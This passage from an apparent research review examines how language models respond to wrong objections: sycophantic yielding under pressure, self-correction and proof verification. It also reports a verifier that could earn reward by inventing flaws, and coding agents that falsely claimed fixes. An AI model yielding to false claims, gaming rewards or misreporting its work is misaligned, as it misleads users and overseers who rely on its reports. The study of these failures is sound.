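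Because the user never pushed a right answer, these results measure only resistance to wrong answers. The rise from 6.4% on shallow questions to 29.7% on deep ones could come from a fall of about 2 in d′ alone or about 1 in c alone. To tell which, researchers would also have to push right answers on puzzles the models had got wrong.

### Flips and deference

A model that adopts a wrong answer may have known the right one, or it may not have. Yang and colleagues used the models' first replies to tell these cases apart. Each model saw every question in 13 conversations, one for each kind of pressure, and answered it afresh each time before the user pushed back. For each conversation, the researchers checked the model's first answers in the other twelve. They counted the question as solvable for that model if at least 80% of those answers were right, and as unsolvable if at most 20% were. They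 called adopting the wrong answer a flip if the question was solvable and deference if it was unsolvable.

On deep puzzle questions, the models flipped in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%) and deferred in 114 of 321 (35.5%). Claude Sonnet 5 flipped in 1 of 80 conversations and deferred in 13 of 24. So when models yielded on hard puzzles, they mostly had no reliable answer to begin with.

A model that defers to the user has not always misjudged the critique. In 251 of the 321 conversations, the model's first answer was wrong, so the user was right to doubt it and wrong only about the replacement. The conversations that began with a right answer give a cleaner comparison, because every objection in them was invalid. In these, models switched to the user's wrong answer 3.0% of the time on questions they could usually solve, and 38.6% of the time on questions they usually could not solve, where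 a right first answer was probably luck. The second rate is about the same as when their first answer was wrong (34.7%).

This is the study's most direct evidence about judging critiques. The answers were right and the objections wrong in both cases, but the models gave in about 13 times as often when they could not reliably work out the answer. However, the 38.6% comes from only 27 concessions in 70 conversations, and two models, MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5.2, made 17 of those concessions. The plausible range is 19% to 52%. Being able to solve a puzzle is also not quite the same as being able to refute a particular claim about it, as the equations show.

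### What maximum reasoning changed

At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna adopted no wrong answers in 1,196 conversations about puzzles and equations. They also solved these problems much more often. On deep puzzle questions, accuracy before any pressure rose from 69.9% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 24.4% to 98.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on equations rose from 0% to 99.4%.

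The drop in adoption for Claude Sonnet 5, from 19.2% to zero on deep questions, makes the model look somewhat better than it should. Yang and colleagues had to exclude its replies on 14 items, mostly the largest puzzles and systems, because they exceeded the 64,000-token limit. Among conversations that they could observe in both settings, adoption fell by 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna.

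The result also does not show that the models checked the objections. Once a model has solved a puzzle, it can reject a different answer simply by comparing it with its own. Longer reasoning may have helped because it made refuting the user easier, or because it left almost no puzzles on which the model had to defer to the user. The effect is the same for someone relying on the model, but the difference matters for problems that a model cannot solve even at maximum effort. Only the ability to refute a claim would help with those problems, and these puzzles were too easy to test whether it does.

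With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed the user's preference in 25.2% of conversations about personal choices, down from 44.2% without it, while GPT-5.6 Luna hardly changed (91.0% and 89.6%). These choices have no right answer, so neither result counts as better judgement.

### Reviewing an answer when nobody has objected

If checking helps models judge objections, it should also help when a developer only tells a model to review its answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models and several kinds of task in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* The models received no outside information about whether their answers were right. The experiment measures only whether a model can find and fix its own mistakes, without the social side of a critique.

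Their most checkable task was satisfiability, or SAT. In a SAT problem, the solver gets a list of conditions, such as "x1 is true or x2 is false", and must find a setting of the variables that meets all of them. A solution can be much easier to check than to find, as with a Sudoku. Their least checkable task was answering multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Stav and colleagues report changes as shares of all questions. The table converts them into shares of the answers that were initially right or shares of those that were initially wrong.

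| Model | SAT: right answers spoiled | SAT: wrong answers repaired | Exam: right answers spoiled | Exam: wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 50% | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 74% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | under 1% | 68% | 63% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | under 1% | 58% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for the exam) | 0% | 100% | 27% | 16% |

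On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their wrong answers and turned almost none of their right answers into wrong ones. On the exam, four of the five models turned most of their right answers into wrong ones. Their scores still rose slightly because they had few right answers to begin with.

Checkability is probably not the only cause of this contrast. In the second prompt, the model was told to go through the conditions one by one for SAT, but to write a general critique and then a new answer for the exam. Bohnet and colleagues' work on Blocksworld suggests that instructions of this kind can make a large difference. Many of the right answers on the exam may also have been guesses. Apart from Gemini Pro, the models got only 19 to 33 of the 200 questions right, and a model that replaces one guess with another will lose most of the answers it guessed right. That would fit Yang and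 colleagues' finding that models easily gave up right answers to puzzles they usually got wrong.

A fairer comparison uses BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks on which the models all followed the same steps of answering, criticising and revising. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each task from 1 to 100 on how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. They compared these ratings with the average gain from self-correction. The rank correlation was 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. The two ratings were only weakly correlated with each other (0.19), and the gains were almost uncorrelated with how well the models did at first (0.05), so neither the overlap between the ratings nor initial performance accounts for the result.

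Individual models were less consistent. The correlation with verifiability was 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, which had little room to improve on some of the tasks. Some tasks also did not fit the pattern. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic puzzles of the same type as Yang and colleagues', even though the raters gave them only 36 for verifiability. The puzzles scored 97 for reasoning, so reviewing may have helped by letting the model work through them again. Matching brackets had the highest verifiability rating, 83, but gained only 3.1 points. Reviewing failed most clearly on tasks that scored low on both ratings. Movie recommendations scored 8 for verifiability and 12 for reasoning, and reviewing those answers made them worse by 4.3 points.

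d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tried a simpler version with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model answered a question and then answered again after a prompt beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". Its accuracy in mathematics rose by 8.4 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. On cryptic crossword clues it rose by less than half a point, from 9.7%. On Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid, it stayed near zero.

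These results do not divide neatly into checkable and uncheckable tasks. A cryptic clue contains wordplay that confirms the right answer, and a program can check Rush Hour moves almost instantly. But the model could solve almost no Rush Hour boards, and recognising that a solution is wrong is not enough to find a better one. The model may also have been too weak to follow the wordplay in cryptic clues reliably.

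Even the gain in mathematics is weaker evidence of checking than it looks. The published counts imply that the model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rose because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. By Lee's formula, reconsidering at those rates helps any model that starts with accuracy below about 51%. The model may still have been somewhat better at spotting its errors than these rates suggest, because it probably replaced some wrong answers with other wrong ones, which don't count as corrections. On crosswords, it corrected 7% of its wrong answers and changed 62% of its right answers to wrong ones.

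Models also change approach without prompting, but these changes were a poor sign that they had caught an error. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that when GPT-4o visibly switched approach partway through a mathematics problem, it was right 33.8% of the time, compared with 65.8% when it did not switch. Hard problems presumably cause more switching, which would explain some of the gap. But even among attempts at the same mathematics problem, the small Qwen model was less accurate when it switched.

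### Whether uncertainty explains the results

A model that cannot check an objection is often unsure of its own answer too, so it may yield mainly because it is unsure, not because it cannot check. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) developed a method called MUSE to measure how far uncertainty drives yielding. They tested seven models on questions about medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business.

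They began by asking each open model the same multiple-choice question 100 times, and GPT-5.4 50 times, and recording how much the answers varied. Their measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a)

p(a) is the share of replies that chose option a, and the sum runs over all options. If the model gives the same answer every time, H is 0. If it splits evenly between two answers, H is 1, and a 90–10 split gives about 0.47. Guo and colleagues then gave the model four of the options, including the right one, and let it choose. Finally, they suggested a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to decide between that and its own choice. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

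Models switched more often when they had been uncertain. For diagnosis, the average switching rate was 29.0% at zero entropy and 39.6% when entropy was above zero. The rate also rose from 24.5% to 35.1% for treatment, from 16.2% to 29.9% for business and from 10.1% to 37.6% for economics. The effect varied a lot between models. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.0% to 77.2% in economics, while Olmo 3.1 32B's hardly changed in treatment or business.

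Uncertainty explains only part of why models switch answers. Models that had given the same answer every time still switched to a wrong one in 10% to 29% of cases, depending on the subject. Guo and colleagues call this pure sycophancy, which seems too strong because a model can repeat the same mistake 100 times, and they did not separate models that started out right from those that started out wrong. The user in this version also expressed no opinion and only asked the model to consider another option. Guo and colleagues also found that models switched more often when the suggestion was more plausible, even if their earlier answers had been perfectly consistent. This suggests that a model's consistency does not fully capture how it assesses a new claim.

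Other experiments looked only at right answers. In Lee's study, the model's initial confidence predicted fairly well whether it would abandon a right answer. But Qwen3-4B still abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given a probability of at least 90%, and OLMo-2 7B abandoned 12.8%. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used a stricter test of knowledge, keeping only questions that a model answered correctly both before and after the options were swapped. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on 32.8% of these when a user stated a wrong opinion, and on 38.6% when the user pushed back without giving any content. Gemma-2-9B changed its answer on 0.8% after the same contentless pushback. These are small models, and the differences between them suggest that training affects how easily a model abandons a right answer, even when it can answer the question correctly.

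Uncertainty and checkability can be compatible explanations, because checking is one way to become certain. A model may doubt its own answer, the user's objection, or both. With the equations, a model could be quite unsure of its own solution and still be sure that the user's was wrong. With the deep puzzle questions it was often unsure of both, and with the capital of France it was sure of both without checking. Models gave in most on the deep questions, less on the equations and least on the facts. We would expect this order if doubt about the objection determines whether models give in, and if an easy check and a solid memory can each remove that doubt.

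Lee found that Qwen3-4B abandoned 12.4% of its right answers when it completed its reply, but 38.7% when it reached the 1,024-token limit. This may be because the model was cut off before it could finish its check. But the questions that produced the longest replies were probably the hardest, so the model may have been less confident in those answers to begin with.

A better test would keep the question, the model's answer and its confidence the same, and vary only how hard the wrong objection is to refute. Guo and colleagues varied how plausible the suggestion was but not how hard it was to refute, and Yang and colleagues varied the difficulty by changing the question. The puzzle generator Yang and colleagues used calculates min_k for every wrong answer to a question, so they could push two wrong answers to the same question, one easy to refute and one hard. If models gave in more to the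 one that was harder to refute, uncertainty about their own answer could not be the reason.

### Differences between subjects

If checking protects models, they might resist wrong claims best in mathematics and worst in subjects that depend on memory. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions in 13 subjects, asking each question once normally and once with a supposed expert vouching for a wrong option, such as a physician for a medical question. The expert's claim came with the question, before the model had answered, so the test measures how easily a wrong suggestion sways a model rather than how it judges a critique. The table shows how often three models chose the expert's wrong option.

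| Subject | GPT-4 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 43.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| High-school mathematics | 79.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| College mathematics | 88.9% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| Anatomy | 66.4% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| College medicine | 68.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| International law | 94.2% | 11.7% | 5.0% |
| Global facts | 98.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |

Some of these results fit the idea that models judge critiques better when they can check the claim themselves. All three models resisted the expert best in elementary mathematics and worst on global facts. Within mathematics, they followed the expert more often as the material got harder, as expected if the effort of checking matters. But GPT-4 followed the expert much more often in college mathematics than in anatomy, which relies mostly on memory. As with Yang and colleagues' puzzles, a hard calculation gave less protection than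 a well-known fact. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, followed the expert on 97% of elementary mathematics questions and 84% of professional medicine questions. A model that small may be unable to check arithmetic that GPT-5 can check.

The sizes of these rates should not be compared with those from the other experiments. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that each sycophancy benchmark makes its own choices about how many turns to run, how the user pushes back and whether the user names an answer, and that these choices may affect the results. Celebi and colleagues also describe some of their figures for individual subjects as averages over all their models when the figures are GPT-4's, which makes the differences between subjects look far larger than they are for newer models.

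The figures for GPT-5 count every question on which the model chose the expert's option, even if it had chosen the same option without the expert. GPT-5 chose the expert's option on 47 questions, but on 35 of them it had already made the same mistake without the expert. Only 12 of its 1,302 answers changed to the expert's option, and seven of those had been right. The subjects in which GPT-5 appears most suggestible may therefore just be the ones in which it makes the most mistakes.

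## Claims checked by calculation and mathematical argument

A model without tools can test a mathematical objection by redoing the step the critic disputes, substituting the critic's value into the problem, trying a small case, or solving the whole problem from scratch and comparing answers. Some of these methods take far less work than others, and any of them can give the wrong verdict.

### Ways to test an objection

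Suppose a model has to solve √(2x + 3) = x and answers x = 3. A user objects that the model missed x = −1, because squaring both sides gives x² − 2x − 3 = 0, which factorises into (x − 3)(x + 1) = 0. If the model redoes these steps, it will find no mistake in the algebra. But if it substitutes −1 into the original equation, it will find that the objection is wrong, because the left side is √1 = 1 and the right side is −1. Squaring introduced the false solution because 1 and −1 have the same square.

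Redoing a step works well when the critic disputes a plain calculation, such as 47 × 6. It fails in this example because the user's steps are all correct but the user left out a necessary check. It also fails if the model repeats its own mistake.

A model can check a solution by substitution only if the critique gives a value, so it would have had nothing to test if the user had said only that a second solution exists. A value can also satisfy the equation and still be the wrong answer. If a question asks for the larger solution of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a critic's answer of 2 satisfies the equation, but the right answer is 3.

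*Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) suggests why testing a wrong value might help a model reason. The argument is theoretical and rests on the unmeasured premise that models attend to a problem's stated conditions and tend to overlook implicit ones. Testing a wrong value would then work as a "collision test" that exposes the overlooked condition, such as the rule that a square root is never negative.

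Checking small cases can refute a general claim but can't prove one. If a critic says that the first n odd numbers add up to n² + 1, the case n = 1 disproves this, since the sum is 1, not 2. But if a critic objects that n² + n + 41 is not always prime, a model that tried only the first dozen values of n would wrongly dismiss the objection, because the first failure is at n = 40.

A model can test any rival answer by solving the problem again, but this takes as much work as the original solution and makes no use of what the critic said. If the new answer matches the old one, the model may have misread the problem twice. If the two differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. A matching answer also doesn't show whether a particular step is faulty, because bad reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer.

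### Correct work under pressure

*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up roofs and bridges. The forces at every joint have to balance, so anyone who can do the sums can check a solution step by step. The models first solved each problem from its text and drawing. In a separate run, they received a correct solution from a student who insisted it was wrong. The student said friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key all disagreed with it, and asked where the mistake was. To pass, a model had to state that the work was correct and name no faulty step.

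| Model | Problems solved | Correct work upheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |

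The thirteen models upheld between 46.5% and 98.5% of correct work, a spread of 52 points. Without pressure, they solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of the problems, a spread of 32.5 points. So the models differed more in how they handled the student's objection than in how well they could do the problems. They also rejected correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves. Gemini 4 Argon did so in 1.6% of these cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 50.0%.

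The models were much more alike at finding real errors. In 163 solutions, the student had reversed signs in the equation that balances the turning forces, and in 52 the student had confused bars under tension with bars under compression. This time the student asked only whether the work was correct. The models flagged the error and named the right step in 90.4% to 100% of cases. Together, the thirteen models called flawed work correct only 30 times in 2,795 attempts. The conditions were easy, because the solutions were neatly typeset and the error almost always came in the first or second step.

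These results can't give a valid d′, because the student applied pressure only when the work was correct. Apostolakis and colleagues never asked a neutral question about correct work, so a model that rejected half of it may have given in to the student, or it may tend to find fault with solutions in general. A tendency to find fault would also help it catch nearly every real error. That tendency can't explain Gemini 4 Argon's results, though, since that model upheld almost all the correct work and caught almost all the errors.

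Memory may have affected even these results. GPT-5.6 Sol upheld correct work 19.1 points less often on new problems than on textbook ones. Models may be more likely to uphold familiar solutions, but the researchers didn't test this explanation. They also ran the models at different levels of reasoning effort, so small differences in the table mean little.

### False theorems

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, gave models a harder task than the truss problems, where a model could at least follow a finished solution. They had GPT-5-mini turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible false statements. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then checked and refined the results, leaving 504 problems. The researchers asked ten models to prove the false statements and counted a response as sycophantic if the model produced a supposed proof without noticing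 the flaw. That count includes models that could not tell that the statement was false. The false statement also came with the question, so no model was defending its own answer.

GPT-5 did best, with a rate of 29.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, with 70.2%. Petrov and colleagues also took the 321 problems that originally asked for a proof and compared those each model had solved in their original form with those it had not. A small model trained to grade proofs marked the solutions, so some problems are probably in the wrong group.

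| Model | Tried to prove the false version: original solved | Tried to prove the false version: original not solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.6% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Grok 4 | 41.0% | 45.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.4% | 43.2% |

Most models were fooled by a false version of a problem much less often when they could solve the original. For Grok 4 and gpt-oss-120b, the rate hardly differed between problems they could solve and problems they couldn't. Even GPT-5 tried to prove more than a fifth of the false statements whose true versions it had proved.

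The other 183 problems originally asked for a final answer, such as a number, and the false version usually asked for a proof that some other answer was right. A model can expose such a claim by working out the answer and comparing. It can't do this with a false statement about, say, a general property of polynomials. To see whether this mattered, the researchers compared the two kinds of problem after matching them for difficulty. Most models were fooled more often by the proof problems, by up to 22.5 points for Qwen3-235B. But Grok 4 and both DeepSeek models were fooled more often by the final-answer problems, by 18.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.1. Evidently, being able to check a proposed answer doesn't help if the model starts justifying that answer straight away.

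The benchmark leaves out the claims that would be easiest to refute, because the researchers told GPT-5-mini to avoid statements that substitution or elementary guesswork would quickly disprove. One example starts from the equation 7ˣ + 13ʸ = 2ᶻ, whose only solution in positive whole numbers is x = 3, y = 2 and z = 9. In the false version, the model is told to prove that at least two solutions exist. To refute this, it has to rule out every other combination. If the false version had instead given z = 8 with the same x and y, one substitution would have refuted it, because 343 + 169 is 512 and 2⁸ is 256. The high rates therefore apply to false claims that take a lot of work to refute, and they come from 2025 models.

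Some failures also occurred because the models didn't check the problem at all. When the prompt told models to validate the problem before solving it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by 34.1 points. Much of the improvement across models came from responses that solved the intended problem without telling the user that the statement was false.

### Informal proofs

An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, which no program can check directly. It falls between a calculation and a matter of judgement, because a model can examine each step but readers may disagree about how much explanation a step needs.

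In early 2025, language models were poor at checking mathematical arguments. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) gave them pairs of solutions to olympiad problems, one correct and one containing an obvious fallacy, and asked which was correct. Only two models beat guessing, a DeepSeek model by 7% and o3-mini by 2%.

Later that year, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported much better results from stronger models in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad problems. Mathematically trained annotators spent over 500 hours judging the 1,860 steps and found 780 of them wrong. The researchers then asked 29 models to judge the same steps. Their published averages imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught about 79% of the wrong steps and wrongly flagged about 12% of the correct ones, while GPT-4.1 caught about 14% and wrongly flagged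 about 2%. If flagging a step counts as accepting the critique "this step is wrong", d′ is about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.0 for GPT-4.1, and the criterion is about 0.2 and 1.6. GPT-4.1 was therefore worse at telling right steps from wrong ones and also much more reluctant to flag any step.

Raising gpt-oss-120b from low to high reasoning effort increased its balanced F1 from 61.5 to 74.6. Balanced F1 is an average that is lower when a model does well on only one kind of step. Taking a majority vote among as many as 16 quick judgements barely improved the results of the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a model has to follow a proof step by step, so many quick readings can't replace a careful one.

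The researchers also compared solving with verifying by having each of the three models that wrote the solutions judge its own steps. For each solution, they compared the share of steps that were correct (the solve rate) with the share on which the model agreed with the annotators (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher for all but a few problems, and they conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving.

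The comparison is biased in favour of verifying, though. A model that approved every step would get a verification rate equal to its solve rate without checking anything. The annotators also marked any step that depended on an earlier mistake as wrong, so a model that spotted one early error could judge a whole run of later steps correctly. The result does show, more modestly, that the models' objections to their own steps were right more often than wrong.

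A model can judge a proof less accurately if it has worked on that proof before. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that a model asked to check its own proof in the same session tends to accept its own errors. Starting a new session helped, but the model still missed subtle flaws in proofs it had written. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a similar system in which one critic kept its memory of earlier rounds. On one problem, that critic accepted incomplete proofs seven times, while a critic that saw each proof fresh rejected all of them, and human referees agreed with the rejections. The critics also mistakenly accepted one proof that rested on an unsupported claim and, on another problem, mistakenly rejected every version of a solution that the referees judged correct apart from minor revisions.

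### Training a model to judge reported flaws

In the proof experiments described so far, a model had to find flaws. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge whether flaws reported by another model are real, which is very close to judging critiques.

The first step was to train a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a broadly sound one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Training rewarded the verifier when its score was close to a human expert's. If a proof deserved 0, the verifier could therefore invent a flaw, give the proof 0 and still get the full reward. It would then be like the reader who objected to 47 × 30 when the real error was in 47 × 6.

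To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues added what they call meta-verification. Experts rated the verifier's analyses according to whether the flaws they reported existed and justified the score. The researchers used these ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which sees the problem, the proof and the analysis. It gives the analysis 0 if every reported flaw is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. An analysis with no unfounded flaws can earn 1, as long as it describes the proof accurately and its score fits the flaws it found. They then trained the verifier again with a new reward:

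reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × meta-verifier's rating

The format term is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, an analysis that lists only imaginary flaws now receives no reward, even if its score is perfect. After this training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

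Those ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, so they show that the verifier learned to write critiques the meta-verifier would accept, but not how often the meta-verifier was right. Shao and colleagues don't report how often it accepted valid and invalid critiques, so nobody can calculate its d′. They say that judging a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and that models learn it from fewer examples, but they give no figures for either claim. The last two rounds of training provide some indirect evidence that the meta-verifier was accurate. In those rounds, an automatic process replaced human labels, and a majority of meta-verification runs had to confirm each reported problem. Spot checks showed that the resulting labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

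The meta-verifier also has a narrower job than a model facing a critic. Its instructions are not to solve the problem and to ignore flaws the analysis missed. If an analysis finds no fault in a badly broken proof, the meta-verifier must treat that as reasonable. This makes sense for judging critiques, because a critique can be valid without being complete. The meta-verifier also isn't defending its own proof, and no user is pressing it to agree.

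*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tried a related idea on 21 research-level proofs. Its system has to confirm a suspected flaw before reporting it. In three trials, it found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs. It also objected to one proof that the human expert had accepted. The proof divided by numbers that the stated definition allowed to be zero, though specialists usually assume they aren't zero. Whether the objection is valid depends on whether the proof may rely on that unstated convention, which calculation can't settle.

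### Persuasive errors and imaginary faults

A claim can mislead models badly even when it has a definite mathematical answer. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models, each with and without a reasoning mode, on 20 new or adapted probability problems that invite a wrong intuition. The problems need only elementary mathematics, but the models averaged 59% on them, compared with 96% on ordinary textbook problems.

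The researchers then added a wrong suggestion, beginning "My take", to each problem. When the suggestion was only a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 11% on average, relative to each model's earlier score. When the researchers added a fallacious justification of their own, accuracy fell by 7%. When they used a wrong answer and explanation that another model had produced, it fell by 34%, which would take a model from 59% to about 39%. Every model was affected, and reasoning mode did not clearly reduce the effect.

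This is evidence that models can be persuaded to accept wrong claims even when they can check them, but it has limits. The suggestion came with the question, so it was not a critique of an answer the model had given. Explanations from other models were taken from the best-performing model that had failed each problem, so they contained mistakes that a strong model had already made. Because the wrong answers could differ between conditions, the 34% doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning attached to them.

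The problems are also hard to check quickly, because a probability usually can't be substituted back into the problem. One of them alters the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another. Here the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, which is the one the contestant wants. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens a door with a sheep behind it, and it happens to be the ordinary one. Several models advised switching doors, which is right in the classic puzzle but wrong here.

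A model can check whether the contestant should stay or switch by listing the cases. If the contestant first picked the valuable sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the car, the host revealed the ordinary sheep half the time. If the contestant picked the ordinary sheep, the host could not have revealed it. The contestant is therefore twice as likely to have the valuable sheep as to have the car, and should stay. The steps are simple, but a model has to set aside the familiar answer of switching before it will work through them.

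Models can also change right answers to wrong ones when they review their own work. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) had five models, all without extended reasoning, answer textbook questions in materials science, look for problems in their answers, and revise them. On the 1,025 questions without images, the models changed 342 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 233 wrong answers. The published scores imply that these were about 10% of their right answers and about 14% of their wrong ones. In 69.6% of the changes from right to wrong, the model had written an invalid critique of a correct solution, then accepted the critique and acted on it.

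Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that checking a solution in materials science often takes nearly the same knowledge as producing it. One of their questions asks for the minimum yield strength of a spring steel, the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently. The answer comes from the formula U = σ²/2E, where U is the energy the steel must absorb, σ is the yield strength and E is its stiffness. With the values in the question, σ is 926 megapascals. Suppose a critic says the formula is U = σ²/E and the answer should be 655 megapascals. Substituting 655 into the critic's formula gives the required energy, so the check succeeds even though the formula is wrong. To catch the error, the model has to remember the 2, or derive it from the fact that the energy is the area of a triangle under the graph of stress against strain.

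### Whether checking requires the ability to solve

A model can sometimes check a claim about a problem it can't solve. For example, a model that can't solve a system of equations can still reject a wrong solution by substitution, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. But the two abilities seem linked, since most models in the *BrokenMath* results resisted false theorems better when they had proved the true ones.

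In a second example, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 129 of the 200 truss problems but upheld the student's correct work on 152, so it upheld at least 23 correct solutions to problems it had got wrong. It also caught 91.4% of the sign errors, so it wasn't just approving everything. The model may have judged solutions better than it solved problems partly because the student's work came with force diagrams, which it didn't have when solving the problems itself.

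*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) more broadly tested models on proving university-level theorems informally and on judging 888 model-written informal proofs. The table compares how often six of the models could prove theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams with how well they judged proofs. For d′ and c, rejecting a flawed proof counts as a hit and rejecting a valid proof counts as a false alarm.

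| Model | Theorems proved | Flawed proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 48.9% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 1.42 | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.0% | 70.6% | 21.9% | 1.32 | +0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0% | 37.9% | 3.6% | 1.49 | +1.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 0.82 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.8% | 49.0% | 6.0% | 1.53 | +0.79 |
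| gpt-oss-120b | 2.2% | 38.7% | 4.8% | 1.38 | +0.98 |

GPT-5.5 proved over 20 times as many of these theorems as gpt-oss-120b, yet the two were about equally good at telling valid proofs from flawed ones. GPT-5.5 was far more inclined to reject proofs. Kong and colleagues found a similar pattern on exam problems that appeared in both tasks. Better provers rejected more flawed proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but they also tended to accept fewer valid ones. Proving ability was only weakly related to overall judging performance, with a correlation of 0.21.

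The similar values of d′ may partly reflect how the researchers chose the proofs. They kept only those on which a smaller model's verdicts varied between attempts, which removed the easy cases where a stronger model might have stood out or a weaker one done well. The models also judged whole proofs, with no critic pointing to a particular line.

A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee a valid critique. When Kong and colleagues required a model to give the right reason too, GPT-5.5's success rate on flawed proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. Its explanation of the fault was therefore wrong or incomplete in about a quarter of its correct rejections. The share was about 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, which rejected far fewer proofs. Almost all of GPT-5.5's mistaken rejections came from excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. Being good at avoiding an error didn't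 reliably make a model good at spotting it. Faulty reasoning caused 28% of GPT-5.5's own failed proofs but accounted for 66% of the flawed proofs it mistakenly accepted.

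## Claims checked by running code, a proof assistant or a search

A model that rechecks a calculation without tools can repeat its own mistake. If it runs the calculation as a program instead, the computer produces the result. An external checker, such as a code interpreter, proof assistant or search engine, is a program or source outside the model that returns evidence about a claim. The model can still make mistakes when it turns the critique into a test, runs the test or reads the result.

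### From a bug report to a verdict

Suppose a model has written this Python function to find the median of a list, which is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even number of entries:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

One user reports that the function gives wrong answers for lists of even length. To test this, the model picks such a list and works out the correct answer. The median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, but `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns 3, so the report is valid. A model that tried only 1, 3, 3 and 5 would wrongly reject the report, because the two middle values of that list are the same and the function correctly returns 3.

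Another user reports that the function fails on unsorted lists because it never sorts them. This report is wrong, and `median([3, 1, 2])` correctly returns 2. But if the model tries 3, 1, 2 and 4, it gets 3 instead of 2.5. It might conclude that the second user is right, when the failure comes from the bug that the first user found. Running the same four numbers in sorted order would show that their order isn't the cause, because the function still returns 3.

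Models also misread results in real projects. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) studies coding agents, models that edit files and run commands over many steps. One agent reported that it had fixed a database's setup, but its code discarded every command it was supposed to pass to the database. Agents sometimes made such false claims after they had made real edits and their checks had passed.

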